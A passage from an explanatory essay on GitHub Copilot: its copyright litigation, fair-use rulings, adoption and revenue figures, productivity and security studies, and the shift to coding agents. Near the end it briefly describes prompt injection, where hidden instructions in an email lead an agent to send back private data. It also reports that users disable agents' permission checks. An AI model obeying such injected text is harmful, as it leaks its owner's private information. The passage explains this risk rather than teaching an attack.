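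One of the programmers' main claims relied on Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids intentionally removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a copyright notice. Another was that the companies had broken open-source licences. In May 2023, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed claims including fraud, unfair competition and negligence, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He let parts of the DMCA claim and the licence claim continue. Later he decided that the DMCA claim required identical copies, which the programmers hadn't shown. He then dismissed it for good but kept the licence claim, as National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports.

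The programmers appealed the DMCA ruling, and the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the appeal before the rest of the case was over (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit grants interlocutory appeal of DMCA CMI claim*, 2024). In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), decided on 16 September, the court ruled against them. The judges accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of harm and could sue, but reasoned that Copilot creates a new work that never contained a copyright notice, so there is nothing for it to remove.

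This is a bit strange when the new work is nearly identical to an old one, as the programmers alleged. Retyping another person's function without the name at the top has the same effect as deleting the name. The court said such copying may be ordinary infringement, but it refused to turn ordinary infringement claims into DMCA claims. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because the programmers' reading would have expanded a narrow law into a new source of liability.

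The programmers also tried to argue that the companies had stripped out notices before training. The court wouldn't consider this argument because the programmers hadn't properly raised it. The judges said "the complaint is not about training" (quoted in Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*). Other programmers could still make that argument.

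In the two contract claims still before Tigar, the plaintiffs accuse all three companies of breaking open-source licences and GitHub of selling licensed material. Duane O'Brien, who runs the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the appeals court had answered a narrow question and hadn't decided whether the companies honoured the licences. After almost four years, the courts in the main lawsuit over Copilot have not ruled on whether its training was fair use.

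### What courts have said about fair use

Other cases have tested Friedman's claim more directly. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, compares three US rulings from 2025.

| Case | What the company copied | Ruling on fair use | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Summaries of legal points, to build a legal search tool | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal in September 2026 |
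| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books, to train a language model | Training was fair use, but building a library of pirated books wasn't | Settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books, to train a language model | Fair use on the evidence in this case | Authors asked to appeal in 2026 |

Meta's win helps AI companies less than it seems to. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training on protected works without permission would usually be illegal, because a model can flood the market with similar works and reduce the incentive to create them. He ruled for Meta because the authors hadn't developed the evidence. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors want the Ninth Circuit to review the decision. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) notes that neither this ruling nor the Anthropic one binds other courts.

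The decision against Ross carries more weight. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The trial judge had found that Ross's product competed directly with Thomson Reuters', according to Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path-Breaking Decisions on Fair Use*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the appeals court for doing "a disservice to fair use". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed the case wasn't about generative AI, but that lawyers expect other courts to test its reasoning on generative models very soon. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that a judge there seemed open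 in October 2026 to Anthropic's argument that training on song lyrics is fair use.

Copilot would probably do better in court than Ross. Ross copied from a company to compete with it, while most of the projects in Copilot's training data do something other than write code. Copilot does compete with some of them, since a programmer who gets a date-handling function from Copilot may not install a date-handling library. But most of these libraries are free, which makes lost sales hard to prove. Chhabria's argument about flooded markets is a bigger threat, and so is the copied output, which a court could treat separately from training. Friedman may turn out to be right about training on public code, but the law he presented as settled in 2021 is still unsettled.

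## Did Copilot show that language models were useful?

The legal dispute didn't stop people from using Copilot. GitHub began selling it to individual programmers on 21 June 2022, and it had hundreds of thousands of subscribers within a month. This is good evidence that people wanted Copilot, but weaker evidence that it made them more productive, since people can enjoy a tool that doesn't save them time. Whether it persuaded other companies to build products on language models is a separate question.

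### Who used Copilot and who paid

Copilot cost $10 a month and was free for students and open-source maintainers, according to CIO Dive. Most of the later figures come from Microsoft's calls with investors, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 400,000 | Subscribers |
| January 2023 | 1 million | Everyone who had used it so far |
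| January 2024 | 1.3 million | Paying subscribers |
| July 2025 | 20 million | Everyone who had used it so far |
| January 2026 | 4.7 million | Paying subscribers |
| July 2026 | 50 million | "Users", with no definition |

The first figure is a little generous. Microsoft gave it a month after the paid release, and GitHub offered a 60-day free trial, so many of these subscribers might not have paid anything yet. The 1 million in Reuters' *Microsoft attracting users to its code-writing, generative AI software* (2023) includes anyone who tried Copilot once and gave up.

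Microsoft's count of 1.3 million is more convincing because these people or their employers were still paying a year and a half after the release. It had also grown 30% in a quarter. Over the same quarter, the number of organisations with the business version rose from 37,000, the figure in CRN's *Microsoft Q1 2023 Earnings*, to more than 50,000.

The bigger totals are weaker evidence that people kept using Copilot. A GitHub spokesperson confirmed that the 20 million were "all-time users", according to BusinessGhana's *GitHub Copilot crosses 20M all time users*, and neither GitHub nor Microsoft reported how many used it each month. New Kerala's *Microsoft's AI Boom* put the total above 26 million in late 2025. A few months later Microsoft (2026) counted 4.7 million paying subscribers, fewer than one in five users. The rest may still have been using it, since students still got Copilot free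 and GitHub had added a free plan for everyone. But the published numbers aren't enough to calculate a retention rate, and there is no public figure to compare with the roughly 60% that Friedman saw among GitHub's own engineers.

Copilot also became a large business. In July 2024, Microsoft reported that GitHub was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year and that Copilot accounted for over 40% of GitHub's revenue growth that year. By then, Copilot was a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it.

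Copilot's revenue doesn't show that it is profitable, though, because running the models is expensive. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that Copilot would move to usage-based pricing, and listed heavier use of Copilot among the reasons for a lower profit margin in its cloud business. Copilot's revenue then grew by more than 60% in one quarter, Microsoft (2026) reported in July. Some of that growth probably came from charging heavy users more. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the credits customers spent on GitHub's agent features more than doubled in the next quarter.

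By then Copilot was a very different product, with agents that could work on their own and a choice of models from several companies. The subscribers from 2022 and 2023 are therefore better evidence about the tool Friedman launched, and there were enough of them to show that many programmers found it worth $10 a month.

### Did it make programmers faster?

The most famous estimate of how much time Copilot saves comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers, gave Copilot to 45 of them at random and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56%. The sample was small, so the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

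The task was close to ideal for Copilot. Programmers have published code for thousands of small web servers, JavaScript was one of Copilot's best languages, and participants didn't have to understand an existing program first. Several of the researchers also worked for GitHub or Microsoft. But because participants were randomly assigned, the study is still decent evidence that Copilot could save a lot of time on a small, standard job.

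*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary work instead, combining experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer that covered 4,867 developers. Each company gave a random group access to Copilot and withheld it from the rest for a time. Developers who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests, and less experienced developers gained more. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

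A count of pull requests is an imperfect measure, because people can split the same work into smaller pieces, and it doesn't show whether the code was good. But this is the best evidence on Copilot itself, because it comes from thousands of people doing their normal jobs over months.

A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the opposite effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could. METR didn't test Copilot, however. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a rival editor, with Anthropic's Claude models. (Friedman was an early investor in the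 company that makes Cursor.)

The earlier inequality, in which a suggestion saves time on average if p × S > R, helps reconcile these results. A freelancer starting a web server from nothing saves a lot of time, S, when the model gets it right, and can check the result by running it. Someone who has maintained a large project for five years often already knows what to change, so S is small. R is large because the code has to fit a big system and the unwritten preferences of its reviewers. METR's programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The length of those suggestions probably mattered too, since rejecting a grey line takes a second and rejecting an edit across several files takes much longer.

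Programmers were also poor judges of the effect. METR's participants thought afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time, when they had actually taken 19% longer with it. The freelancers underestimated the time they saved, guessing 35% when the measured figure was 56%. This is a good reason not to put much weight on early reviews of Copilot, whether enthusiastic or angry.

METR tried again with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thinks they are probably too low, because the study missed some of the people and tasks that gain the most from AI. Some programmers refused to join a study that would make them work without AI, and others held back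 the tasks on which they most wanted it.

None of these trials covers the 2021 technical preview. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot probably helped moderately with everyday work, more with small new programs, and little or not at all when experts worked in code they knew well.

### Was the code secure?

At the launch, Friedman hadn't seen any reports of Copilot introducing security bugs. Within two months, researchers had reported many. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios based on well-known types of security weakness, such as building a database query from text typed in by a stranger. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote were vulnerable.

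The researchers deliberately chose situations where a mistake was easy to make, so this doesn't mean 40% of all Copilot's code was insecure. They also didn't measure how often people make the same mistakes. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) measured this by having 58 students write a program in C with or without an AI assistant. Students with the assistant produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others.

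Better models haven't solved this on their own. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, gave 80 tasks to more than 100 models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found security flaws in 45% of the results. It used different tasks from Pearce and colleagues, so the two percentages don't show that code became less secure. Models had become far better at writing working code, but Veracode found that code from newer and larger models wasn't noticeably more secure. A programmer can see whether a feature works but may not notice a security hole until someone exploits it.

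Models can also look for these holes. Friedman pointed out at Stripe's conference in April 2026 that models had recently found decades-old bugs in Linux and OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He expects defenders to end up with the advantage because they can search their software for bugs before releasing it, but he also expects a chaotic period in which "stuff's going to get hacked constantly".

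### Friedman's call for AI products

Friedman thought Copilot had settled whether language models were useful. In a 2022 Stratechery interview about the democratization of AI, *Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross*, he said he had left GitHub expecting other people to start building products with the models right away. He was surprised when hardly anyone did. Researchers kept producing new capabilities, but people who build products had barely begun to use them.

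That summer he and Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, published a call for AI products and offered to fund startups through a programme named AI Grant. ChatGPT came out a few months later. They had made a very good prediction and put money behind it before the idea was popular.

Friedman still had to look for founders a year after the launch, which also counts against the claim that Copilot persuaded the industry. There were sensible reasons to doubt that its success would carry over to other products. Programmers can run code to see if it works, they're used to fixing errors, and GitHub had a huge supply of examples for training. A legal or medical assistant would have none of these advantages to the same degree. OpenAI also kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, so many people who wanted to copy Copilot couldn't have started much earlier.

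Copilot's influence is easier to see inside Microsoft. Visual Studio Magazine (2024) quotes Nadella as saying that GPT-3, and then its use in GitHub Copilot, convinced him this generation of AI would be different. He was speaking to investors in hindsight, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI before GPT-3 or Copilot existed. Still, Microsoft later gave the Copilot name to its assistant for Word, Excel and its other office programs, and that assistant had over 30 million paid seats by July 2026. It's hard to know how much of this Microsoft would have done without ChatGPT, which gave every large technology company a reason to hurry.

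### Was it the first mass-market AI product?

Introducing Friedman at the Stripe conference, Patrick Collison said he thought Copilot was "the first mass market successful AI product". Taken literally, this is wrong, because spam filters, Google Translate and YouTube's recommendations all relied on machine learning and had hundreds of millions of users years before Copilot. Gmail had even used a language model to complete people's sentences since 2018.

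Collison presumably meant products built around the newer, larger models. Even among those, Copilot has competitors. AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model makes up the story as the player types, passed a million players in 2020. Jasper, which used GPT-3 to write marketing copy, had paying customers before the Copilot preview opened. Copilot had more subscribers than Jasper by late 2022, and people relied on it at work, unlike AI Dungeon.

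"Mass market" also overstates Copilot's reach. Copilot was for programmers, and about 1 million people had tried it by January 2023. Analysts at UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users that same month, two months after its release. Patel more carefully describes Copilot as the most widely used application of modern AI models before ChatGPT, though more people may have tried AI Dungeon. It's safer to call Copilot the first product built on a large language model that a big profession paid for and used every day.

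### From suggestions to whole tasks

The Copilot of 2021 suggested code for a programmer to accept, whereas a coding agent takes a description of a task, edits several files, runs the tests, fixes what fails and opens a pull request. GitHub couldn't make a language model useful in pull requests in 2020, but by October 2026 agents were starting 40% of them, according to Constantin's report from GitHub's annual conference, *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* (2026).

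The exact share depends on how pull requests are counted. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* says that Microsoft put it at more than one-third on an investor call the same week, and that pull requests from agents had increased sixfold in six months. In July, Microsoft had reported that one in three "involves an agent", which could include requests that a person opened and an agent reviewed. These figures all cover activity across GitHub, where every major company's coding agents work, so they don't measure Copilot's own success. Pull requests are also only proposals, so agents could write a much smaller share of finished software than the share of pull requests they open, if people reject more of their work or if agents make smaller changes.

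The original Codex model needed something else to pick out its working attempts. An agent can do this itself by running the project's tests, if they are good, and the programmer never sees the failures. If the tests are poor, someone has to read a long change they didn't write, which brings back the checking time that GitHub worked hard to reduce by showing suggestions in grey text.

Volunteers who maintain open-source projects feel this most. Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, said in Every's *Transcript* that agents created 17 million pull requests in March 2026 alone. His interviewer said the maintainers he talks to are drowning in them. Daigle denied that they are all "slop" and described tools that let maintainers decide whose requests to accept. GitHub also offers an agent that reviews code and a feature that can complete the final steps of a pull request within limits the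 programmer sets. AI can now do both jobs in pair programming, writing code and checking it, which leaves the human to decide what to build and how much of the result to trust.

Friedman is enthusiastic about this. He joined Meta in 2025 to work on AI products, and he and Gross were both still there when they spoke at the Stripe conference. He called the present "a golden age for tinkering" and told a story about a skin scanner he had bought on eBay, which wouldn't run because the seller had left out a hardware key. He had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the academic papers and write new software for it, at a cost of about $100. (Stripe's transcript attributes the story to John Collison, but the rest of the conversation makes clear that it's Friedman's.)

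He also said "this is the slow part". People at AI companies still have to choose experiments, hold meetings and sleep, and he described removing them from the research process as the main project at every lab. He expects progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can do the research themselves. His argument assumes that people are the main limit on research. If computing power or the time experiments take matters more, automating the researchers would help less. In 2021 he had told worried programmers that there would always be problems for humans to solve, and this forecast makes that harder to take for granted.

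Friedman was more cautious about personal agents, which can use someone's accounts and devices. He had connected one to the cameras in his house and told it to do whatever it took to make him drink more water. It ordered him to the kitchen, watched him drink a bottle and sent him a photo with the words "Good job". He enjoyed this, but when the conversation turned to ordinary consumers, he said, "it's not safe right now".

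Friedman's main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An agent with access to email might follow a stranger's message as if its owner had written it, and send back private information. He said everyone he knows runs coding agents with the permission checks turned off, so they rely on the model to behave well. The original Copilot, by contrast, could do little harm until a programmer accepted its code. Friedman keeps his own agent away from any inbox that strangers can write to.
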